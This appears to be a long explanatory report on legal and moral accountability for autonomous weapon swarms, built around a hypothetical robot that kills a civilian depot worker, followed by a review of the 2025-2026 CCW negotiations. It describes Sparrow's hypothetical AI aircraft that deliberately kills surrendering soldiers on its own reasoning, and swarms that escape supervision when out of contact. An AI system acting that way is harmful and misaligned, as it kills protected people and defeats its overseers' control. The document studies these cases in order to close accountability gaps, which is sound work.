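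The engineers who collected the training pictures are further from the crime, and may have finished their work years before the war. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* considers it unreasonable in most cases to punish a programmer who neither intended nor foresaw the robot's acts. The ICC could not try the engineers' company either, because the court has jurisdiction only over natural persons, as ICC Forum notes. Scharf and Bazzy would extend the idea of a commander to developers and procurement officers, but this fits badly with the Čelebići test, because an engineer at a private company usually has no power to prevent a robot's attack in a captured town or to punish anyone for it.

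The worker's family could try to sue. In ordinary civil law, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that D's exact behaviour was unpredictable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. Wrongful shootings are a foreseeable kind of harm from an armed robot.

The family would probably lose anyway if D's maker were American. Human Rights Watch explains that US courts protect a military manufacturer if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the company didn't hide a danger that it knew about and the government did not. Another rule bars claims arising from combat. It protected the maker of the weapon system that the USS *Vincennes* used to shoot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Even without these protections, the family would have trouble proving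 a defect in D's software, because a weapon can kill civilians while working exactly as designed.

### Precautions before the robots set out

The duty of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I fits what went wrong better, because it binds those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Besides verifying the target and sparing civilians, they must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

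The commander gave a machine standing permission to fire, which amounts to deciding on a set of attacks in advance, even if nobody planned the one at the depot. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, so that duty would apply to the survey even if D had been unarmed.

Several precautions were feasible with existing technology. The commander could have telephoned the depot's manager to ask who was working that morning, broadcast a warning to leave the building, or required D to detect a weapon before firing. The commander could also have sent an unarmed robot with a camera instead of D.

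The duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, but the treaty doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. A contribution to a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) describes precautions as a continuing obligation, sometimes even during the attack, for people with the authority and practical ability to take them. Some states have limited certain precautions by formal declaration. Once D had entered the hall, no one had the practical ability to cancel the attack.

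Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. On that view, D could itself carry out the duty to cancel if its software were good enough. The argument is reasonable for a machine that can reliably recognise surrender, wounds and working clothes. D couldn't, so its commander can't rely on that argument. If neither the machine nor a person can detect that an attack has become unlawful, the only remaining precaution is not to let the attack begin while the machine is out of contact.

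This gives the family a strong argument that someone broke the rules, but it doesn't give prosecutors a war crime to charge, because Article 85 does not list inadequate precautions by themselves as a grave breach. Inadequate precautions are still evidence of recklessness, grounds for discipline, and a breach by the state.

### Reviewing the whole group as a weapon

Before D reached the depot, Article 36 required any state that had joined the Protocol to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies or develops the weapon, and again when it acquires or adopts it.

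Lawyers who reviewed D alone might well have approved it, perhaps after watching it guard a gate, in radio contact, on a range where the only people were soldiers. But the shooting also depended on the rule that let the group reassign the hall, the rule that made D follow B, and how D was designed to act without a link. Two of the three robots that remained active were unarmed, yet their software helped determine where the gun went. The depot illustrates why a legal review should cover such software, as CSIS proposes for the Pentagon's directive.

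*Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute at West Point, applies Article 36 to how a swarm combines its members' readings into one action, and describes three designs. Responsibility is easiest to trace when the swarm may engage only if every member's own threshold is met. It spreads across the whole group when the swarm succeeds if enough members reach their targets. If the swarm follows a leader, responsibility depends on whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

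The essay is too optimistic about the unanimous design because it assumes that each member's agreement includes a human confirmation, as it did in small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war. If the members are machines trained on the same pictures, they may all classify the worker as a soldier without any person confirming it. The essay's main recommendation avoids this problem by having the reviewer identify in advance where human judgment occurs in each mode of operation. For D in its out-of-contact mode, the reviewer would have had to write that none occurred after launch, and might then have asked for a lock.

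A review protects nobody if the state skips it or keeps the result secret. Scharf and Bazzy point out that Israel, for example, has not joined the Protocol and so is not bound by Article 36. Malik and colleagues found no state that had publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. If a state bound by Article 36 skipped the review, the state would be in breach, but the officials involved would face no criminal penalty.

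### What the state owes

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and that breaches its obligations. Neither condition generally requires a guilty mind. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues add that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the act. A stricter test, which asks whether the state had effective control of the operation, is meant for groups outside the state. Lawyers sometimes use it instead, but applying it to the army's own robots would make the case needlessly difficult.

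Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if the case demands it. This covers the people who fielded D, although D itself is not a member.

The family's government would still have to prove a breach. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction. If the army had checked the building, issued a warning and tested D on people in protective suits, its state could argue that the death was tragic but lawful. Here, the lack of precautions makes that defence weak, and the state would probably be responsible.

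Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility could be assigned to the state relatively easily, but shows how hard it would be for a victim's family to enforce a claim in American courts. The United States allows some civil suits against itself, with exceptions for policy choices, combat and events abroad. A shooting by a robot in a foreign war could fall under all three. The combat exception prevented the families of passengers on the Iranian airliner from suing the United States. The worker's relatives would depend on their own government to take up the case, and it might have other priorities after a war.

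### Human Rights Watch and the military lawyers

Human Rights Watch concludes from these difficulties that fully autonomous weapons would leave a gap in accountability. A soldier who murders a civilian is guilty even if the commander knew nothing, but if a robot does the same thing, there may be no one to convict. The organisation argues that compensation from the state doesn't fill this gap, because it neither condemns anyone nor deters future commanders.

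Military lawyers reply that the law has always dealt with the person who uses a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute essay, the rules bind a commander who employs a swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike. Scharf and Bazzy, citing an American paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, add that a commander's duties come from authority over the operation and don't depend on controlling every shot. On this view D is a weapon, not a subordinate, so the failure of command responsibility is unimportant because nobody expects a weapon to stand trial.

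The reply is right about duties: the commander had to take precautions, and the state had to review the weapon. It is less convincing about punishment. An artillery officer normally chooses the target, so a court can ask what the officer knew about it, whereas D's commander had never heard of the worker. Existing law can apply to this commander, but a court will often find only negligence, which seldom amounts to a war crime.

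Human Rights Watch chose a comparison that favours its conclusion. If a human sentry had stood in the hall and made the same mistake honestly, in bad light, the sentry would have committed no war crime either, and few people would say that the law had a gap. Criminal law leaves many deaths in war unpunished because they were accidents. A machine removes a culprit only where a human sentry would have been guilty, for instance one who saw that the man might be a plumber and fired anyway. D can kill in that situation without anyone having had a guilty state of mind.

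The organisation's argument also covers only weapons without effective human oversight, which excludes machines whose operator can review and veto their attacks. D's operator could do this in the yard but not in the hall. A military could therefore truthfully describe its swarm as supervised and still create the gap whenever the radio fails.

### Facts that would change the answer

On the facts so far, the state is probably responsible, the commander could face discipline or a charge of negligent killing, and a war crimes conviction is unlikely. Quite small changes to the facts would alter these conclusions.

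| Area | If investigators found that... | The likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order | the commander told D to let nobody near the survey robots | A strong direct case against the commander, because the order covers civilians |
| Order | the commander authorised fire only in the yard, and the software dropped this limit when it reassigned the hall | A weaker case against the commander; attention moves to design, testing and review |
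| Limits | someone switched off a lock that stopped D firing without a link | Evidence of recklessness against that person, if they understood the risk |
| Testing | the commander had read that D often mistakes suited workers for soldiers | A good case wherever recklessness is enough |
| Testing | the manufacturer deliberately hid those results from the army | A weaker case against the commander; the manufacturer could lose one of its protections |
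| Logs | the operator saw the worker on screen, and an order to stop would still have reached D | A possible case against the operator for letting the attack continue |

The entry about a lost limit is the most worrying for a swarm. The commander gave a lawful order, the operator entered it correctly, and D followed the instructions it had. The fault lay in software that perhaps nobody had tested with an armed member in the group.

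Investigators would need good records to distinguish these cases. The Lieber Institute essay lists what such records can show, including when sensors disagreed, how confident the system was, and whether its classification fluctuated before settling. If D's log showed the worker's score swinging between 40% and 93% for several seconds, a court would have evidence of the kind of doubt that Article 50 addresses. A design that let D fire on the first score above 90% would then look much worse than one that waited for the score to settle.

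A perfect log wouldn't prove that D's sensors were accurate. According to the essay, an enemy who had slowly corrupted the group's shared picture could leave records that look orderly. The log also belongs to the army under investigation. Human Rights Watch notes that prosecutions for command responsibility typically need the state's cooperation and internal military evidence. In the depot case, the state that may owe compensation for the worker's death would hold the order, the test reports and D's memory.

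## Is there a responsibility gap, and what would close it?

Several people might deserve blame for the worker's death at the chemical depot even if no court convicted any of them, because moral responsibility doesn't depend on what a treaty counts as a crime. But some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can cause wrongs for which nobody deserves blame, a situation they call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 (The Irish Times, 2023).

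### Matthias and the learning machine

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manufacturer's manual what the machine will do, and so has control over it. The operator is therefore responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for faults. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle's maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

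Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. Engineers don't write out every rule that such a machine follows. They may train a neural network, whose knowledge consists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use also changes in response to its surroundings, which its makers don't control.
3. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
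4. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Neither its maker nor its operator can therefore predict or control what it does, and blaming them would be unjust.

He adds that society can't do without such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap.

One of his examples is a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it crosses and records how difficult each stretch was. It later drives into a hole because the ground there resembled an easy stretch. The operator did not order it to go that way. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

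The fifth step is the weakest, because someone who can't predict a particular error may still know how often errors occur. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine won't err, but responsibility doesn't normally require a guarantee. A bus company that knows its brakes fail once in a thousand journeys is responsible for running the buses, even though it can't predict which bus will crash.

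### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may be avenging other robots. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

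If the programmers warned the army about the machine's limits, they may not be to blame for what it does. Even if they didn't, a truly autonomous machine can make choices they neither encouraged nor foresaw, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander's orders influence such a machine but don't determine its actions. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. But an army would have to mourn a machine like that as it mourns its soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines.

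Sparrow then adds the moral premise that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks combatants owe even their enemies this much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow uses child soldiers to answer the objection that a machine must be either a tool, in which case its user is responsible, or an agent, in which case it is responsible itself. A child with a rifle makes decisions that no commander fully controls, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. He thinks robots may remain in a similar position, between tool and agent, for a long time. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, argues that his argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong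 in principle.

Neither argument fits the depot's escort robot, D, very well. D killed the worker because it misclassified him, not for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense of being unpredictable, it may be similar enough to long-range artillery for its commander to remain responsible. Matthias's argument fits better, but it is strongest for machines that learn in use, and D may have finished learning before it reached the depot.

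### What a swarm adds

A swarm can create a responsibility gap even if none of its machines learns in use or has purposes of its own. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a "many hands" problem that arises when many AI agents interact to produce a collective action. At the depot, the rules for reassigning the hall, following B and acting without a link were each reasonable for some missions. Together, though nobody planned it, they put an armed machine that nobody could contact in a room where civilians wear protective suits.

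Robots in a group can also change one another's behaviour. For example, four escort robots might normally fire at 90% confidence but, to help them respond to ambushes, lower their threshold to 80% for two minutes after another escort fires nearby. If one robot shoots a worker by mistake, any colleague whom the software scores at 85% becomes a target, and each new shot restarts the two minutes. The robots could kill many workers this way, even though the officer who approved the rule did not intend it.

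This is a case of emergent behaviour. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) argues that a swarm modelled on insects or birds inherits the risks of natural swarms along with the qualities armies want. Testing can find some dangerous combinations of settings, but not all of them, because even twenty on/off settings have more than a million combinations.

Even so, "no one's plan" can be a poor excuse, because somebody decided to send these machines out together and could have asked whether anyone had tested them together. Responsibility was also divided before swarms. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* cites research by Merel Ekelhof showing that no single person fully controls ordinary military targeting, because different people find, track and engage the target. A swarm divides control further and leaves less time between steps.

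### Accepting the risk in advance

Armed forces usually reply that the commander accepts the risk by using the weapon. Gunners, for example, know that some shells land off target, and the officer who orders the barrage is responsible for the deaths those shells cause.

Sparrow finds this a strange way to treat a weapon that its makers call smart. He argues that an autonomous weapon is distinctive because it chooses its own targets, and that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. That is plausible for his vengeful aircraft but much less so for a machine like D, since people can be responsible for a risk without controlling the outcome. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible for the danger even though he doesn't control which child picks it up. Blycha and colleagues take the same view of civil liability.

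Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots beforehand, which they call "blank check" responsibility.

At the depot, the reply works only if the commander knew the risk. A commander who sent D after reading that it mistakes one suited civilian in 20 for a soldier knowingly accepted that risk and deserves blame for the result. A commander who had seen only figures for D guarding a gate had no estimate of the risk for the whole group in a steel building, and so did not knowingly accept it, but may deserve blame for not asking.

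The reply also doesn't easily explain why the commander is responsible for this particular death. Suppose a second commander sends an identical robot into an identical depot, but the hall happens to be empty. Both commanders took the same risk, so it is hard to explain why one is morally worse. The worker's family will want someone to answer for his death, not only for taking a risk. But the same puzzle arises when one drunk driver kills someone and another gets home safely, and nobody concludes that there is a responsibility gap for the death.

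### Harm that nobody answers for

Another reply is that societies already live with harm that is nobody's fault. Matthias himself gives the example of a Mars vehicle, controlled remotely with a 20-minute signal delay, that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Sparrow also tolerates some unexplained deaths in war. He objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

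How far this tolerance should extend depends on who bears the risk. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common, which frighten healthy people. That seems acceptable because the patients who get false alarms belong to the group the program protects.

D's threshold involves a similar trade-off. A lower threshold protects the robots from enemy soldiers but puts more civilians at risk. Here the army gets the protection, while the worker suffers from the errors without having agreed to the risk. His death would be easier to compare with the false alarms if the army paid his family and changed the software. The reply is also weaker for a second death from the same cause, because the army would already know that D confuses suits with uniforms, and the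 death would no longer be the kind of accident that societies forgive.

### Sharing responsibility across an organisation

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that an army can divide responsibility for the actions of autonomous weapons through its chain of command, since it already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* sketches such a division for swarms, in which engineers are responsible for whether the display shows uncertainty accurately, operators for monitoring the swarm and intervening, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures.

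This works quite well in the depot case. The reviewer tested D alone, the engineers trained it on pictures in which suits indicated soldiers, and the commander didn't ask who was working that morning. Each can be fully to blame for a particular omission, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's. On these facts there is hardly a moral responsibility gap, even if there is one in criminal law.

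Everyone involved may blame someone else. The engineers can say they met the specification, the commander can say the reviewers approved the weapon, and the reviewers can say nobody told them about steel walls. An army can prevent this by assigning duties before the mission, including the duty to check how the machines behave as a group.

In a harder version of the case, no one is careless. The army tested D on suited workers, telephoned the depot and broadcast a warning, and D still shot a man no one knew was there. Nobody deserves blame, but the army as an organisation can still answer for the shooting, since it chose to field D and benefited from it. It can explain, apologise, pay and change its rules, though it can't feel guilt. Matthias has also come to look beyond individuals. He told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

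### Four gaps

The "responsibility gap" is several problems. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* classifies them using a scheme by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, and the table applies that scheme to the depot.

| Gap | What is missing | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Missing only if everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision | Perhaps nobody can say why the software scored the worker at 93% |
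| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to citizens | The army holds the records and may publish nothing |
| Active responsibility | A person aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Nobody made sure that D would be safe without a link |

Philosophers have argued most about culpability, but closing the gap in active responsibility would have kept the worker alive.

### The moral crumple zone

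Institutions under pressure to blame someone may choose the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers, summarises a moral crumple zone as one in which the person absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation, and that person is usually the nearest operator.

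D's operator is an ideal candidate. The operator chose the escort setting and was the supervisor on duty, so officials could truthfully say that a trained soldier was supervising the robots. They would leave out that the soldier had no picture from the hall and no way to stop D.

Putting a person in the loop can therefore make accountability look better than it is. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, supervisors oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. While D was in the hall, its operator lacked the first two. That report also warns that human-in-the-loop rules may shift responsibility from institutions to front-line staff.

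It would be equally wrong to excuse an operator who saw the worker in time and did nothing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that investigators distinguish between overload or lack of competence, a culpable breach of the rules, and reasonable disagreement about what the rules should be. It adds that operators can feel deep remorse even when they broke no procedure. An army may therefore still have to look after an operator it has cleared.

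### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The standard of meaningful human control is supposed to prevent these gaps, but for years nobody explained in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions.

The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, that person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what its effects may be.

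Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a robot that avoids walls by itself can satisfy both. The account overlaps with the rival idea of meaningful human command, since Hepworth and colleagues also object to micromanaging machines.

D failed the tracking condition. The commander armed D to protect the survey from enemy soldiers, so D should have responded to whether the man was an enemy soldier. It responded instead to his suit, which is ordinary work clothing at a chemical depot. The bidding software also failed the condition, because it reassigned the hall according to travel time without accounting for the reasons to keep an armed robot in contact.

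The tracing condition is harder to judge. The engineers understood the classifier but had never heard of the depot, and the commander, who knew the depot, may not have understood the classifier. Whoever wrote the bidding rule may not have known that anyone would add a gun to the team. If nobody was in a position to understand how these parts would work together, the tracing condition failed, even if a good log later let investigators name everyone involved.

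The two conditions are more useful for identifying what went wrong than the question of whether a person was in the loop, but they are less helpful to an officer deciding whether a system is good enough. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in the account that needs resolving before designers can put the account into practice. The word "always" also sets a very high standard for a swarm with a million combinations of settings. An army could meet that standard more easily by using fewer settings than by training someone to understand them all.

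### Making the state pay

As Malik and colleagues describe it, Rebecca Crootof's proposal of "war torts" deals with the machine's lack of criminal intent by making the state responsible instead of an individual. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation.

The law of state responsibility does not require a guilty mind, but the state may still have a defence if it made an honest and reasonable mistake. Strict liability, which requires payment even when nobody was at fault, would remove that defence and help the family even in the version where everyone was careful. It would also give the defence ministry a reason to improve its robots. If D meets 60 suited civilians and shoots one in 20, the ministry should expect to pay for three deaths, which might be more than the cost of retraining the software.

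Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for those who deploy AI systems, including swarms, as an open legal question. They warn that it would discourage people from using such systems at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure against the liability. That would be a serious drawback for a hospital, but some discouragement would be desirable for armed robots that can't recognise a civilian.

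Compensation would at least impose a financial cost on the army that caused the worker's death, but it would leave other problems. A rich state might treat it as a routine expense. No individual would have to explain anything, and the family would still need a court or commission with power over the foreign state.

### Telling the legislature

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising offensive cyber weapons that act without human approval of each attack and could affect civilian infrastructure. Armies could adapt the proposal for armed swarms. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable harm to civilians, and confirm that someone had reviewed who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. The oversight body would then publish a redacted finding.

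A written notice is easy to fake, so the body could question the reviewers in closed session. Malik and colleagues think false testimony would be harder to keep consistent, but they know of no direct test of this.

Few legislatures could use the scheme today. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that only the American congressional intelligence committees might be legally able to receive such a notice, and only for operations under intelligence law, which excludes many military ones. In Britain and Australia, the laws that give the committees access to secrets also keep them away from operations in progress. Canada has a better model, in which a minister can block a review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

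The duty also has a loophole if it begins only when officials make an internal finding about command, because they can avoid it by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues would close the loophole by attaching the duty to the authorisation instead.

At the depot, 72 hours would have been too late, because D killed the worker on its first morning there. Notifying legislators months earlier of the decision to field armed escorts could have led one of them to ask how D recognised civilians. This would also be more manageable than sending a notice for every mission, because an army that sent out 40 armed groups a day would produce 14,600 notices a year, and no committee would read them properly.

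Notification addresses the gap in public accountability better than the other proposals, but it does less for the dead man's family, because they can't vote in the country that sent the robot.

### A named commander and a mission file

An army could require one named commander to authorise each armed group of machines and sign a mission file. The file would state the aim, the permitted targets, the area, the known error rates and what each machine does if it loses contact. Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, which would register every AI system to an identified legal person and check its actions as they happen against rules that software can read. They also apply this design to military mission plans.

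The depot example shows why the file should be ready before the mission. If the page on lost contact had read "D keeps authority to fire", the commander would have had to approve it or strike it out. A commander who had signed next to a 5% error rate would also find it difficult to claim ignorance later. The file would help to satisfy the tracing condition and replace Champagne and Tonkens's blank cheque with acceptance of a stated risk.

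A signature doesn't give the commander control, however. If superiors insist on the mission and the software arrives sealed, the commander may become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The same is true of someone who must sign too many files to review them properly. The commander should be able to refuse, demand another test or remove the weapon from the group. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* states the general principle that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority.

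Accepting responsibility in advance also has moral limits. If things go badly, the person who accepted it can fairly owe a victim's family an explanation and lose their command. But imprisoning them for murder would be unjust if no reasonable check could have found the error.

### Records that outsiders can examine

Mandatory logs would help investigators work out which of the depot's many decisions mattered. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends that the records be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration is visible, and that they include the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome. Recording those reasons protects an operator whose decision was sensible given what the screen showed.

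An outside body should also hold a copy, since the army under investigation has an incentive to lose the original. That body would need the power to act on what it found. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that an explanation is of little use if nobody can review the decision or offer a remedy.

If everyone took care, a perfect log will show that, and the family will know exactly how the worker died but have no one to blame. Logs can also help people find a fault before it causes another death, but only if someone reads the logs of missions that went well. The logs of D's earlier surveys might have shown that it gave high enemy scores to anyone in a respirator.

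### Limits on area, duration and engagements

Limits on a swarm's area, duration and number of engagements can prevent deaths, while the other proposals mostly deal with what happens after one. The limits also help with responsibility. A commander can't sensibly accept the risk of an armed swarm that may go anywhere and fire until it runs out of ammunition, but someone can estimate the risk of the same swarm operating in an empty yard for ten minutes.

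At the depot, a limit on area would have helped most. If D had been authorized to fire only in the yard, the worker would have lived, provided the software kept that limit when it reassigned the hall. A time limit would have helped only if it had expired before D met him.

Requiring D to get fresh approval after each engagement would not have saved the worker, but it might have saved any colleagues with him. If six people in suits had been repairing the valve, D could have misclassified all of them for the same reason, but the limit would have made it stop after the first shot and ask for approval. Such a limit is most useful against repeated errors from one cause, which identical machines are likely to make.

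These limits carry a military disadvantage, because an enemy who survives the first shot may destroy the survey robots while D waits for an answer. They also don't settle who is to blame for a mistake made within them. The limit on engagements has to apply to the whole group, because if each of 200 drones may attack once before asking again, the commander has authorised 200 attacks.

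## What have states agreed about control and accountability?

By late 2026, states had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems and on some non-binding principles for controlling them, but not on whether to turn the principles into law. They negotiate in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), more than a decade of talks has not yet produced a protocol on autonomous weapons.

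The convention's 128 member states generally decide by consensus, so a single state can block a rule that all the others want. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could therefore be a treaty or only a political declaration. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

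### The December 2025 draft, applied to a swarm

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) doesn't mention swarms. It defines an autonomous weapon as any integrated set of "one or more weapons and technological components" that can choose and attack a target by itself. This definition could cover a whole swarm, including its unarmed scouts and planning software. But a state could also treat each drone as a separate system, which would make several of the draft's rules much weaker. The experts agreed on the draft provisionally, and most of its measures are things that states "should" do.

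**Chain of command.** The draft says states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations that arise from how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It doesn't specify when the human must make this assessment, which is a problem with swarms. At the chemical depot, the commander could have assessed the armed escort, D, in the yard before the software reassigned the hall. That assessment would protect the people in the hall only if it covered every place where the software might send a weapon.

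**Anticipated effects.** The draft bans the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires. A commander doesn't have to foresee which drone will hit which tank if the result is the same either way. Reallocation matters when it changes the result, as it did when D followed a different robot into a steel building. Wherever the first plan put D, its commander would have had to consider its effects at the gate, in the hall and in the bay. In a large swarm, restricting where weapons can fire is easier than studying every possible assignment.

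**Limits on the operation.** States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Each drone has its own clock and map, so it can stay within the time and area limits even when out of contact. A limit on the number of engagements is harder to enforce because the drones have to keep a shared count. Suppose 20 drones are allowed four attacks in total, and jamming splits them into two groups before the first attack. Neither group can track the other's attacks, so together they could make eight. Designers could prevent this by giving four of the drones permission for one attack each before launch, though the swarm would lose an attack if one of those drones crashed before using its permission. If a state counted each drone as a separate system, a limit of four attacks per system would allow 80.

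**Mission parameters.** The system shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This clause is the most awkward for a swarm because the draft doesn't define "mission parameters". If they include each drone's assignment, a person has to intervene whenever the swarm replaces a lost drone, which defeats much of the purpose of using a swarm. If they include only the area, the deadline and the permitted targets, the swarm can reassign drones freely within those limits.

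Turkey favours something like the second reading. According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, its delegate said that a later version of the clause would still allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped the worker at the depot, because the hall was inside the survey area and D entered it without changing any parameter.

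**Deactivation.** People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Switching off one machine in a swarm doesn't necessarily cancel its task. If a supervisor shuts down a drone that is about to hit a school bus, the others may treat it as lost and send a replacement to the same target. The order has to cancel the attack for the whole group, including members that are out of contact. This could be done by making every permission to attack expire after a minute unless the supervisor renews it.

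The draft affirms that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also requires states to ensure individual accountability and to have effective ways of investigating incidents. An army therefore couldn't blame a leader drone for choosing the wrong target. But this doesn't establish which person is responsible, and at the depot several people had each made part of the decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon.

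### What the experts adopted in September

The draft became stricter between December and July but was later weakened. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) described a July version that required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that were not in the December draft. The July version also kept the ban on weapons whose effects can't be anticipated and limited.

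The revised draft that the experts debated on 3 September no longer included explainability or a paragraph on the manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that can't comply with IHL, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement and control. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". An army could argue that checking 20 targets in a minute isn't feasible, but the new words wouldn't release it from the existing duty to take precautions, which is already limited to what is feasible.

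The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair had proposed stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch says that the adopted version of the experts' report does not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. It says that the experts also removed references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and that the report covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. It attributes the weaker text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

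IANS, an Indian news agency, relays a more detailed account from The Washington Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and removed a requirement for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft had no requirement in those words. Its nearest equivalent was the human assessment of legal obligations, so the Post may be referring to that clause or to one that the experts added in 2026.

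If the Post is right, this was the most important change for armed swarms. The rule would have kept a person in the loop for every target AI identified, which would have ruled out on-the-loop supervision of those attacks.

The loss of "predictable" matters less if the rule on anticipated effects survived, because nobody can anticipate the effects of an unpredictable swarm. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. The loss of "reliable" is more serious, because a commander can anticipate the errors of an unreliable weapon. If D mistakes one suited civilian in 20 for a soldier, its commander can plan for that error rate, but few people would call D reliable. A researcher from Nottingham University told the experts that traceability means keeping records from which someone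 can reconstruct a weapon's behaviour, like the logs investigators would need at the depot.

The fate of the clause on mission parameters is less clear. Turkey was still interpreting such a clause hours before the experts adopted the report. A week later, France's delegate said the report lacked, among other elements, limits on a system changing its own parameters, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts may have deleted the clause in the final hours before adoption, or weakened it so much that France no longer counted it.

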